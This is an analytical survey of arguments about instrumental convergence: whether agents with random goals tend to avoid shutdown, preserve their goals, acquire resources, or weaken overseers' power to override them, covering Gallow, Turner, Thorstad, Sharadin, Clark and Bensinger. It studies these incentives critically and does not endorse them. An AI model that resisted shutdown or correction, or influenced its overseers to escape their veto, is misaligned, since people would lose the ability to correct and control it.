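Sia's bias towards keeping her desires appears in a simple case. She will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires now, she will certainly choose *a*. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever prize she currently likes more. Three results are possible: getting *a* with changed desires, getting *a* with her present desires, and getting *b* with her present desires. If her liking for each result comes from the same distribution, the probability that changing is best is only 1/3. The reasoning is the same as in the toy case, except that one side has two states instead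 of three.

Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but he gives an exception. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, and pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. She has to press the right button between presses of the left, and a change of desires gets her to do it. Changing her goals is therefore the best way to achieve her current goal.

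The last bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. Taking the first prize is best only if it is her favourite of the five. If the strengths of her desires for the prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability of this is 1/5, so she is much more likely to wait. Gallow shows that this bias applies to an agent that makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, and also to one that decides each day after predicting what she will want later.

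Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that Sia won't necessarily try to survive, even though death would leave her with no further choices. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play a round that has a 1 in 6 chance of killing her. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again, for up to five rounds. She has six possible plans, because she can take the safe option at any of the five stages or never take it. Five of these plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she is equally likely to prefer any plan, the chance that she risks her life straight away is 5/6.

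This example does less to undermine the case for self-preservation than it seems to, because the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing further to decide. If she faced the same later choices after taking the safe option as after surviving a round of roulette, both options would begin the same number of plans, and her bias against leaving things to chance would favour the safe one. Gallow has shown that randomly chosen desires don't favour survival in every decision, but not that they fail to favour it in the decisions an AI is likely to face. He says he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions.

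### Single plans and what the best plans share

A reader of Gallow's draft objected to another of his results. Gallow proves that for any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, and he applies this to complete plans. The reader imagined two plans for a life of a million actions. One makes a million small changes to the world. The other begins by improving technology and then makes 999,999 changes, each ten times as large. Random desires are equally likely to favour either plan. But the claim that improving technology is convergent means that most of the best plans begin with it, and that can be true even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan in every pair.

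The toy case shows that the reader is right about this. Going to A, going to B and going to C are each as likely to be better than shutting down as to be worse. Yet three times out of four, the best of the four plans involves staying on.

Earlier in the discussion, Gallow had responded to a similar example from the same reader by saying that two of the biases he describes have opposite effects. More plans may begin with an action that gives Sia more choices later, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader therefore also proposed a version in which nothing is random and the improvement doesn't change the number of later actions, so neither bias applies.

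Whether the improvement is still the better choice depends on Gallow's assumption that desires for different worlds are independent. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and an agent has ten moves, each of which can add 1, subtract 1 or leave the counter alone. The agent can instead spend its first move on an upgrade that lets each of the other nine moves change the counter by 10. Without the upgrade it can reach 21 numbers, from −10 to 10. With the upgrade it can reach only 19, the multiples of 10 from −90 to 90. If its desires for the numbers are independent, the upgrade is slightly less likely to be best, because it makes fewer numbers reachable.

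Now suppose the agent wants the counter to end as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −90 to 90. The upgrade gets it closer for 150 of the 181 targets, or about 83%. For many real goals, a near miss is worth almost as much as a hit. Someone who wants a room at 20 degrees will usually be fairly content with 19. For goals like these, Gallow's assumption makes technology and resources look less useful than they are. But the upgrade helps only if some targets are ambitious, and it would never help if they all lay between −10 and 10.

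### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

Omohundro and Gallow both support goal preservation, at least as a tendency. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable steps towards an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The case for convergence relies only on means-rationality. According to the abstract Southan posted online under the name Rhyss (2025), the central claim is that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

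Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She made no mistake on Tuesday, because by then she no longer had the goal, and she didn't refuse any cake on Monday. They argue that she never failed at a goal while she had it.

Readers contested this in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. One argued that Ronya should judge the future by her present goal, in which case abandoning the goal leads to one refused cake and keeping it leads to none. Southan answered that the refusal would be a failure by the old goal, but that goal would no longer be hers. They disagree about whether she should count that refusal when she decides on Monday.

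| What Ronya counts on Monday | If she keeps the goal | If she abandons it | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures by her present goal | 0 | 1 | Keep it |
| Failures by whatever goal she has at the time | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Successes by whatever goal she has at the time, if the new goal is easy enough to achieve ten times | 1 | 10 | Abandon it |

Southan and his co-authors defend the middle row. They argue that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational for AI systems to change their goals, but they don't predict that AI systems will do so. The bottom row describes an agent that would immediately give itself very easy goals, which another reader warned about.

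A critic in the same discussion used one of Southan and colleagues' own examples against them. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose her goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality doesn't forbid people from setting themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail.

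The critic has the stronger argument about the agents that Omohundro and Tarsney describe, because those agents assign utility to outcomes, and an unfinished wall is the same outcome whether or not Marian still minds. But Southan and colleagues are right that this way of evaluating the future is an extra assumption, because choosing effective means to a goal doesn't by itself determine which goal an agent should use to judge what happens later.

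The distinction could matter to engineers, because an agent that scored the future as in the middle row would have no reason to stop people from correcting its goal. One reader doubted that such an agent would be easy to build, because he believed nobody had yet found a satisfactory formal description of an agent indifferent to goal changes or shutdown. Southan also allowed that an AI might protect its goal for other reasons. For instance, it might care about its goal the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, which would include not wanting to become a murderer.

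### Where the derivations disagree

The proofs can all be correct even though their conclusions conflict, because they rest on different assumptions about what survival leads to and how an agent judges a future in which its goal has changed. Some of the conflict also comes from their different standards. Gallow asks whether random desires make an option more likely than chance, while Southan and colleagues ask whether rationality demands it. An agent could usually do better by keeping its goal and still not be irrational if it gave the goal up.

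In the table, a dash marks an item outside the work's main argument. The entries concern what would be best for an agent with a given goal, so they are not predictions that a trained system will do it.

| Item | Turner and colleagues | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Tarsney | Gallow | Southan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Yes, for most relabelled rewards, if the agent maximises long-run average reward and can't leave shutdown | – | Yes, if a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing | No general bias | – |
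| Goal preservation | – | – | Assumed, not derived | Yes, in many simple decisions | Not required by instrumental rationality |
| Self-improvement | – | – | Yes, as far as it amounts to free information | No general bias, and perhaps a bias against it | – |
| Resource acquisition | Conjectured | Yes, where investing in a region returns more than it costs | Yes, if the resource helps with every end | No general bias | – |
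| Keeping options open | Yes, if the wider set of futures contains a relabelled copy of the narrower one | – | Yes, if one range of lotteries includes the other | Yes, other things being equal | – |

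## How the list changes with the description

Every count of "most goals" depends on which states the modeller chose. In the toy case, staying on is best with probability 3/4 because it leads to three of the four states. But the machine itself doesn't determine whether Off counts as one state or several, so another modeller could split Off into several states and get a different probability.

### Five descriptions of one switch

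Suppose a robot can either stay on and settle in room A, B or C, or park in any of six bays and shut down. If a modeller treats each bay as a separate state with an independent reward, there are nine states, six of which involve shutdown. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best with probability 3/9, or 1/3. In general, if staying on leads to *n* states with independent rewards and shutting down leads to *m*, staying on is best with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*).

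A modeller who records only whether the robot is on or off has two states and gets 1/2. A modeller who logs the robot's commands can get the same answer. Suppose that after choosing whether to stay on, the robot gives one more command, numbered 1, 2 or 3. If it is running, the command takes it to A, B or C. If it has shut down, the command does nothing, but the modeller still logs it. Each choice now leads to three possible histories. If every history has its own reward, neither choice has an advantage.

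The last description keeps all six bays but assumes that, under any given goal, they all have the same reward. That leaves only four independent rewards, so the probability returns to 3/4.

| Description | Independent rewards after staying on | Independent rewards after shutting down | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms A, B and C, and a single Off state | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
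| Six parking bays with separate rewards | 3 | 6 | 1/3 |
| Only "on" or "off" | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Every command in a log, even after shutdown | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Six parking bays with one shared reward | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |

The robot and its switch are the same in every row. Splitting shutdown into several states makes it more attractive only if the robot can choose between those states and its goal assigns them different rewards. If a caretaker chose the bay by rolling a die, shutting down would be worth the average of six rewards. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, staying on would be best about 85% of the time, because the best of three rewards is usually higher than the average of six.

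Turner and colleagues' relabelling method doesn't remove the problem. The method can swap the rewards of bay 1 and room A while the other five bays keep theirs. The six bays therefore contain a relabelled copy of the three rooms, with three bays left over, so the theorem favours shutdown.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a similar change of description to challenge the theorem. He starts with an environment in which an agent can enter a room on the left or the right, or shut down for good. He then replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

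If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. For example, if there are 97 places to settle inside Dreamland and three outside, and their rewards are independent, staying outside would be optimal only 3% of the time.

Thorstad sees two ways for Turner and colleagues to respond, and thinks both would damage their argument. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the threat by teaching AI systems about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are alike and value them about equally. He has considerable sympathy for this response, but it gives up the counting argument. If an agent treats a huge network much as it would treat a single shutdown state, we can't infer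 much from shutdown being a single state.

Accepting that most agents would enter Dreamland is less of a problem than he suggests. The theorem covers all the relabelled versions of a reward function, whereas a particular robot has only one. A robot that wants to put coffee on a desk can't do so by counting sheep, so it wouldn't go to Dreamland even if it knew about it. But by the same reasoning, we can't use the original theorem to predict what this robot will do about its off switch.

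Thorstad is right that the number of states can't support the conclusion by itself. There is still a case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown, because goals such as delivering coffee or making paperclips depend on the state of the outside world but not on how the agent counts sheep. For such goals, every state in Dreamland has the same reward, as the six bays do in the last row of the table. This argument assumes that agents are likely to have goals of this kind, which needs its own evidence.

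### The blog that nobody reads

Alexander Turner, who led the work on relabelled rewards, had answered an earlier version of this objection from a commenter named ofer. In the diagram they discussed, one move leads to a dead end and another to several further states. Ofer suggested that the dead end might really be a million states that only look alike to us, in which case optimal agents would tend to choose it.

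Another of ofer's examples adds a record to the world without changing anything else. A student blogs about every action she takes, nobody reads the blog, and the modeller includes it in the state. Two routes that used to lead to the same state now lead to different ones, because the blog entries differ. This "unrolls" the graph of states into a tree with the same number of branches at every point. With two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 complete histories, and each first action leads to 512 of them. If the tree continues indefinitely and every state has an independent reward, all states have equal POWER.

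Turner replied that he had once thought such choices were subjective but had changed his mind. Engineers who train a system decide what it observes and how it acts. A state might be a set of camera images or a Pac-Man screen, and an action might be a number the system sends to a motor. These encodings, together with how the environment behaves, determine the model. Someone who thinks death by the red ghost in Pac-Man is an astronomical number of states is making a claim about the encoding, which anyone can check. Turner said the claim is false, but that if it were true, optimal players would tend to die immediately.

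He also agreed that in the unrolled graph most goals favour no particular action. Rewards that depend on the whole history can favour any behaviour, including twitching for ever. But goals carried over from the original graph depend only on the state of the world, not on the log, so they favour avoiding shutdown as often as before. In the toy case, the three log entries that can follow shutdown would share one reward, so the probability would again be 3/4.

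Ofer thought it made no sense that adding a log with no effect on anything could stop instrumental convergence from applying. Turner answered that this log differs from any ordinary record because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after an explosion destroys the agent. By contrast, a destroyed agent can no longer affect a security camera's footage.

In response, ofer imagined a robot that keeps making choices inside a sealed box, where it has effectively no influence on the rest of the world. In a deterministic world whose physics can run backwards, the complete present state would also usually reveal the agent's past actions, so a description of every atom could contain a log of them without anyone adding one. This is a good point about complete physical descriptions, but engineers don't give their systems such descriptions.

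### A chatbot whose states are only text

One detail of an encoding can change the result. In another of ofer's examples, a chatbot works as a salesperson, and its state consists of all the text that it and the customer have written. The detail here is whether the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window.

Suppose the chatbot sends four messages, chooses each from three possible texts, and gets an independent reward for each complete transcript. We ignore the customer's replies to keep the count simple. One of the three opening messages makes the customer leave. If the transcript still includes the messages the chatbot sends after that, each opening leads to 27 of the 81 possible transcripts, so the one that makes the customer leave has a 1/3 probability of leading to the highest reward. If the transcript ends when the customer leaves, that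 opening leads to only one transcript, while the other two lead to 54 in total, so the probability falls to 1/55.

Turner agreed that when the later messages count, no behaviour is instrumentally useful for most goals. But ofer thought a capable enough chatbot might hack the customer, gain control over resources and stop people from interfering. Turner replied that this assumes a different model. In the original one, nothing in the outside world changes which texts the chatbot can send, so most goals defined over transcripts give it no reason to take over anything. Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding, since ofer later explained that "state" was meant to be the position of every atom in an Earth-like world.

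Turner is right about the text-only model, but a real chatbot might not fit it. A system that receives only text could still learn a goal about sales, which happen outside the text. Turner explicitly set aside the risk that training produces a system with its own goals, so his conclusion covers what is optimal for rewards defined over text and does not establish which goals a chatbot will learn.

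### What knowing the encoding settles

Turner's reply shows that a modeller can't describe an existing machine however they like. If the machine encodes six parking bays as one state, the modeller can't make shutdown more attractive by counting them as six states.

Another commenter objected that this only moves the choice to the engineers. They could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the ghost, and survival. Death and survival would then each lead to one final state, so survival would have no advantage. Turner accepted that more than one encoding is possible, but said it is a question of fact which one engineers will use. He thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice would make little practical difference.

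Before the robot is built, an observer has to guess whether its encoding and its goal will both distinguish the six bays. If the observer gives this a probability of *h*, and otherwise expects the bays to share one reward, then staying on is best with probability 3/4 − 5*h*/12, which equals 1/2 when *h* is 3/5. Two observers who agree about everything else could therefore make opposite predictions if one puts *h* below 3/5 and the other puts it above.

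Even a known encoding determines only which goals the system could have, not which ones are likely. The robot's camera may show clearly which bay it is in, although its goal concerns only coffee. We can count the states by inspecting the encoding, but we need other evidence to know how their rewards are related.

### Whether similar outcomes have similar value

Gallow also assumes that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. A commenter on his paper expected this assumption to fail badly in practice, because agents are likely to value similar worlds similarly. The commenter was still inclined to accept Gallow's conclusion that instrumental rationality gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

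Similarity can make staying on more or less attractive. Suppose each possible goal is to bring a room as close as it can get to some target temperature, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 degrees. If the agent shuts down, the room will be at 10 degrees.

- If staying on lets the agent choose 5, 15 or 25 degrees, shutting down is best only for targets between 7.5 and 12.5 degrees. Staying on is best for 83% of targets.
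- If staying on lets it choose 19, 20 or 21 degrees, shutting down is best for every target below 14.5 degrees. Staying on is best for only 52%.

The agent has three choices of temperature in both examples, but what matters is how widely those choices differ in the respect relevant to the goals. Gallow's assumption of independence and a simple count of states can therefore both mislead. Similarity also depends on the description, since two parking bays can have the same temperature and very different views. The commenter's objection is a good reason to reject independence, but we can't tell from it which differences an agent will care about.

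### The language in which goals are simple

In the same online exchange, ofer suggested that giving more weight to goals that are simple to specify might restore convergence in the unrolled graph. Listing 1,000 arbitrary left-or-right moves takes about 1,000 bits, so few simple goals would reward one particular list. Turner wasn't sure, because some goals about actions, such as always going left, are also simple.

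Arbital's proposed count of programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long doesn't automatically favour simple goals. About half of all bit strings in that range have exactly 1,000 bits, so most of the programs are long if each counts equally. Short programs gain weight if the language allows extra bits that have no effect, because a goal that needs 100 bits would then have about 1,000 times as many versions of any given length as one that needs 110.

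The result also depends on which goals the language can express briefly. Suppose one language needs 100 bits to express "make paperclips" and 120 for "leave everything as it is", while a second language reverses those lengths. If programs can include extra bits, the paperclip goal is about a million times as common as the other goal in the first language and about a millionth as common in the second. A translator program can convert goals from either language to the other, but it might itself take up hundreds of bits, which is a lot when programs are limited to 1,000 bits.

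The commenter on Gallow's paper thought that "most goals" was highly arbitrary at best, and possibly incoherent. On this view, the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that the actual training procedure produces, and it's far from obvious that this would be dangerous. The choice of goals would then be a question of fact, much as Turner made the choice of states. The objection is convincing for predicting what developers will build, although a distribution produced by today's training methods may not apply to later ones.

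### How broad each item is

A modeller also decides how broadly to define each item on the list. Suppose an agent has 20 policies, each equally likely to be best for a randomly chosen goal. Of these, 18 acquire resources, 6 of them by mining, and 1 of those 6 with pickaxes. "Acquire resources" then has a probability of 90%, which just meets Arbital's threshold. "Acquire resources by mining" has a probability of 30%, and "mine with pickaxes" only 5%. An agent that mines with a pickaxe is following all three strategies.

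Breadth can also make a useless category look convergent. "Do anything except mine with pickaxes" includes 19 of the 20 policies, so it has a probability of 95%. Arbital's definition requires a simple way of dividing the strategies into two classes. This doesn't exclude the category, because its description is only one word longer than the description of mining with pickaxes.

A better test is whether a category contains the best policy more often than its share of the policies would suggest. In this example "acquire resources" fails, since it includes 90% of the policies and contains the best one for 90% of the goals. If only 5 of the 20 policies acquired resources, but the best policy was among those 5 for 90% of the goals, an observer would learn something about resources. However, the modeller also decides how finely to divide the policies. Splitting one policy into several versions changes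 the category's share, just as splitting shutdown into six bays changed the probability in the toy case.

How broadly a drive is described can also determine whether a case supports the list or counts as an exception. Arbital treats self-preservation and goal preservation as special cases of a broader strategy of ensuring that future intelligences with similar goals exist. A coffee-fetching robot that lets a faster robot with the same order replace it abandons self-preservation but follows the broader strategy. An observer who expects only the broader strategy will predict this case correctly, but will be less able to predict whether any particular machine will protect its off switch.

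### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case for convergence requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He challenges the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.

On one possible definition, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin's counterexample is Artie, who has applied for a job that he will get only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing is the only way for him to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

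Comparing the probability of success before and after an action can also mislead. Once Artie has the job, he wants tenure. Because he will probably publish regularly, his chance is about 91%. Choosing to publish only sporadically would lower it to 75%, so sporadic publication would seem to work against his goal, even though his chance would be only 0.1% if he never published.

Sharadin solves this by always naming the alternative an action is compared with. For example, publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. He then asks what acquiring extreme resources is supposed to be better than.

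Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal. He thinks this is harmless, because agents will rarely have to choose between only those two options. People could guarantee every agent a basic income, so that moderate resources were always available. He rejects the more worrying claim that extreme resources are better than moderate ones for almost any goal. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum now at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone whose goal is to be middle class would fail by becoming extremely rich.

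Sharadin reaches a similar conclusion on another account, where an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. An agent that wants to count all the sand on a beach is closer to its goal when it has counted 99% of the grains than when it has counted 50%. Getting richer doesn't in itself bring the world closer to a complete count. It might make a complete count more likely later, but a defender who says this is relying on probabilities again and must again name an alternative.

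Open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, are harder for him because more computers could always help. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that having resources is different from trying to get them. Suppose an agent can certainly get moderate resources, which would give it a 40% chance of reaching a target number of digits. Extreme resources would give it a 70% chance, but half of all attempts to get them fail and leave the agent with nothing. Trying for extreme resources then gives it only a 35% chance, so it should settle for the moderate amount.

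Naming the alternative makes the claim more precise, but Arbital already requires this when it compares a strategy with the best available alternative. The remaining disagreement is about how often slightly more resources would help. Arbital's button-pressing agent could always benefit from another star. If there were time, a gum buyer who cared about nothing else might also gain a little by stockpiling gum or guarding the shop. The gum example is convincing largely because the purchase must happen immediately.

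Sharadin sets aside how strong these instrumental reasons are, though he suspects they are very weak. A pure maximiser will act on even a weak reason if nothing counts against it, whereas an agent with several goals may ignore it. His argument therefore defeats the claim that extreme resources help with nearly every goal, but not the narrower claim that they help a maximiser that has an open-ended goal and a good chance of acquiring them.

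### An argument that doesn't count goals

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) tries to avoid having to choose a distribution over goals. It argues that people's power to override an agent reduces how much the agent can expect to achieve. Clark derives this directly from what the goal requires, and so claims that Gallow's criticism about how to distribute desires doesn't apply.

The argument concerns one agent with one goal. Let X\* be what the agent expects to achieve if people never override it, *v* the probability that they do, and L the average loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve X\* − *v*L. If X\* is 100 and L is 80, it expects to achieve 92 when *v* is 10% and 96 when *v* is 5%. Other things being equal, the agent expects to achieve more if people become less willing to override it.

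This result depends on several conditions:

- The goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time with a stable objective.
- People's continued existence and welfare are not part of what achieving the goal means.
- The agent considers its objective settled and expects no benefit from being overridden, either as information or as a correction.
- The average loss from an override stays the same when *v* changes.

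Clark explains that the last condition matters because the typical intervention may become milder as more people become willing to intervene. If *v* rose from 10% to 20% while L fell from 80 to 30, the agent's expected loss would fall from 8 to 6. Clark acknowledges that, with all its conditions attached, the claim is "nearly analytic", meaning close to true by definition.

We can use the toy case to test whether the argument works without a probability distribution over reward assignments. Clark's conditions exclude the 6 of the 24 assignments that rank Off highest, because an agent loses nothing if people put it in the state it likes best. Under each of the other 18, a forced shutdown leaves the agent worse off, provided it would otherwise have reached its favourite state. This is true regardless of how likely each assignment is.

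Suppose we now split shutdown into six bays with separate rewards. If an override leaves the agent free to choose its bay, it loses nothing from a forced shutdown under two thirds of the assignments. The claim remains true for the other third, and would even if only one goal in a million met the conditions. Clark is therefore right that the direction of the effect on a given agent doesn't depend on any distribution. But saying that most agents will have this incentive does require a distribution. Clark instead cites the existing literature on convergence as evidence that such incentives are typical, and also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

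The description of the goal can also determine whether the conditions hold. Suppose someone redirects the coffee robot from desk 4 to desk 5 because the person who ordered the coffee has moved. The override is a loss if the robot's goal is coffee on desk 4, which is the only case Clark's argument covers. If the goal is coffee for the person who ordered it, the override is a correction, so L is negative and the robot does better if people are more willing to intervene.

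Clark also considers agents whose goal is human welfare. Such an agent would fail at its goal if it got rid of people, but it might still gain by influencing the few who can override it. Suppose there are 1,000 overseers in a population of a million, and the agent could produce 50,000 extra units of welfare if nobody could veto its actions. If influencing the overseers lowers each one's welfare by one unit and affects nobody else, the loss is 1,000 units and the agent still gains. But if everyone loses one unit from living under a system that nobody can effectively overrule, the loss is a million units and the agent should leave the overseers alone. So whether the agent has a reason to weaken human control depends on whether its goal counts that control as part of people's welfare.

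## What must be assumed about the agent

If the behaviours on the list are predicted correlates, an observer might expect them from any agent that has a goal, from an agent that cares about only one thing, or from anything that succeeds at a hard enough task. Each prediction needs a different assumption about how the agent chooses or how it got its goals.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

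Thorstad separates the two claims in Bostrom's account of convergence and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: certain things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

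Thorstad uses himself as an example of why Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

A man who wants money but won't rob a bank to get it can still be maximising utility. Suppose the money is worth 100 to him and robbing someone to get it counts as −300. The robbery then has a total value of −200, so he doesn't commit it, but he would accept the same sum as a gift. An observer who knew only that money was useful to him would correctly predict that he would take the gift, but would also wrongly predict that he would rob the bank.

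The coffee robot has a single goal, so nothing it might do to people counts against a plan unless it affects the coffee. For an agent with several goals, an observer also needs to know how it weighs them. Thorstad describes two ways the weights could be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. The agent might treat disempowering people as far less bad than it is, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disempowerment. For example, an agent that counts disempowering people as −1,000 won't do it for a gain of 200. It would do it if it counted disempowerment as only −100, or if it valued the gain at 5,000. Many mistakes in training would have neither effect. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

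Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents with such extreme weights. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and said its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. As with its answer about keys and chests, the model may state the right reason without acting on it. But the refusal is evidence against one version of the danger, in which a machine carries out an order literally because it doesn't know what else people care about.

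In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith expects incentives towards power to show up by default in the behaviour of systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and have "problematic" objectives. Thorstad's bank example is relevant to the last condition, because an objective can be problematic without being bad enough to make an agent disempower anyone.

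### Most goals or most plans

Some writers think the danger does not lie in the agent's values. Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, has said that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about the psychology of AI. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the argument more fully in 2023, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He expects AI that can do science and engineering to outperform people by a wide margin very soon after it exists, so he is concerned with extremely ambitious tasks, such as making a working copy of a human brain in software (whole-brain emulation).

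Bensinger imagines writing down every possible plan in some formal language and drawing one at random, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would succeed in producing a fast brain emulation. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He allows that some successful plans are safe but thinks the vast majority are not, even though no one hostile to people wrote them. If he is right, the danger comes from the task, whatever kind of agent takes it on.

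Alexander Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the origins of instrumental convergence, replied that this argument changes what "most" refers to. The usual claim is that most *goals* favour the same kind of action, while Bensinger's claim is that most *plans* that achieve one difficult goal are dangerous. Turner calls Bensinger's claim "success-conditioned convergence" and argues that both claims require an assumption about how the agent selects its plans.

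Suppose 1,000 plans would produce a brain emulation and 990 of them are dangerous. An agent that picks one at random has a 99% chance of picking a dangerous plan. An agent that rejects dangerous plans and keeps looking will end up with one of the 10 safe ones. If an agent is 1,000 times as likely to think of any given safe plan as any given dangerous one, and carries out the first successful plan it thinks of, it will choose a safe plan about 91% of the time. The plans are the same in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes from the agent. Weighting plans by length still requires an assumption about the agent, because it amounts to assuming that agents tend to find short plans.

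Turner accepts that the world limits what any agent can do. He imagines standing in the middle of a long hallway with a few minutes to spare. One-way doors at either end lead to a room of apples and a room of bananas. He can't eat both fruits in the time he has, no matter how he thinks or what he wants. But the building doesn't determine whether he goes for the apples or the bananas, or stays in the hallway.

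Turner describes what an agent gives up for safety in the same way. Suppose an agent that cares only about success has a 90% chance of producing the emulation, while the best safe plan has a 60% chance. Turner calls the difference of 30 percentage points the alignment tax. The world determines how large this tax is, but whether the agent accepts the lower chance of success depends on how it chooses plans. The danger would lie in the task if no safe plan could succeed, as with torturing everyone for ever, while any danger would come from the agent if safe plans were easy to find. Turner thinks that both matter in between.

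Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects which action a system computes next. One reader pointed out that this amounts to a probability for each policy the system might follow, and need not refer to anything inside it. An observer can state how likely an agent is to choose each plan without attributing a survival motive to it, so the assumption Turner asks for is compatible with reading the list as predicted correlates.

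### The gas in two containers

Another reader thought that Turner had shown too little. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door and someone closes it, we can be confident that the left container won't end up with more than 55% of the particles. The natural explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles would put so many there. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door rapidly to let them through in only one direction, but the small number of such arrangements is still a good explanation of what happens when an ordinary person closes the door.

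The count is persuasive here because there are so many particles. With only 100, the left container would hold more than 55 about 14% of the time. With 10,000, the probability that it would hold more than 55% is far below one in a billion billion, and a real container holds vastly more particles.

The reader claimed only that AI might be like the gas. If it is, "most plans that work are deadly" could be a good first explanation of why a particular attempt ended badly, and the possibility of an agent that would have chosen another plan doesn't refute this. Turner answered that it would still be wrong to blame the plans themselves rather than the way people generate an agent that chooses among them. The reader partly agreed, but thought it could be fair to blame the space of plans if one assumes an even spread over it.

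Developers try to train AI systems to avoid harmful plans, and language models learn from text in which people mostly propose plans that kill nobody. An AI's plans are therefore at least partly selected to be harmless rather than drawn at random from all possible plans, and the important question is how well that selection works.

The share of successful plans that are dangerous still affects how reliably an agent must reject them. Suppose training makes an agent reject 99% of dangerous plans and keep all the safe ones. If 990 of 1,000 successful plans are dangerous, about 10 dangerous plans remain alongside the 10 safe ones, so a random choice among them is safe about half the time. If only 10 in a million are safe, about 10,000 dangerous plans remain, and a random choice is safe only about 0.1% of the time. Nobody has counted the plans for a brain emulation, so Bensinger's "vast majority"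 could describe either case.

A similar dispute arose over neural networks in the LessWrong discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. One commenter objected to the idea of drawing at random from all the networks that perform well in training. The commenter thought the draw should be from the simple ones among them, because training favours simple networks.

### Agents that are not perfect optimisers

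The 2019 theorems about relabelled rewards apply to agents that act optimally, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend them to policies that real systems learn. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) took a step in that direction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* by dropping the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes settings, such as a utility function, and returns a probability for each choice.

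Such a procedure is retargetable from death to survival if some way of exchanging its settings makes it favour survival whenever it would otherwise have favoured death. If *n* different exchanges do this, and no two produce the same settings, at least *n* times as many settings favour survival as favour death. The proof pairs up settings as in the toy case.

In Turner and Tadepalli's simplified Pac-Man example, the player is killed by a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

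| How the player chooses | Favours survival | Tie | Favours death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always picks the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random, with much higher probabilities for better outcomes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random among all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

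Only the last player is not retargetable, because changing its utilities doesn't change what it does. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided the larger set of options contains relabelled copies of the smaller one. It also holds for quantilisers, which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to maximisers because they choose at random from the best few per cent of their options. So making an agent optimise less hard doesn't by itself remove the tendency.

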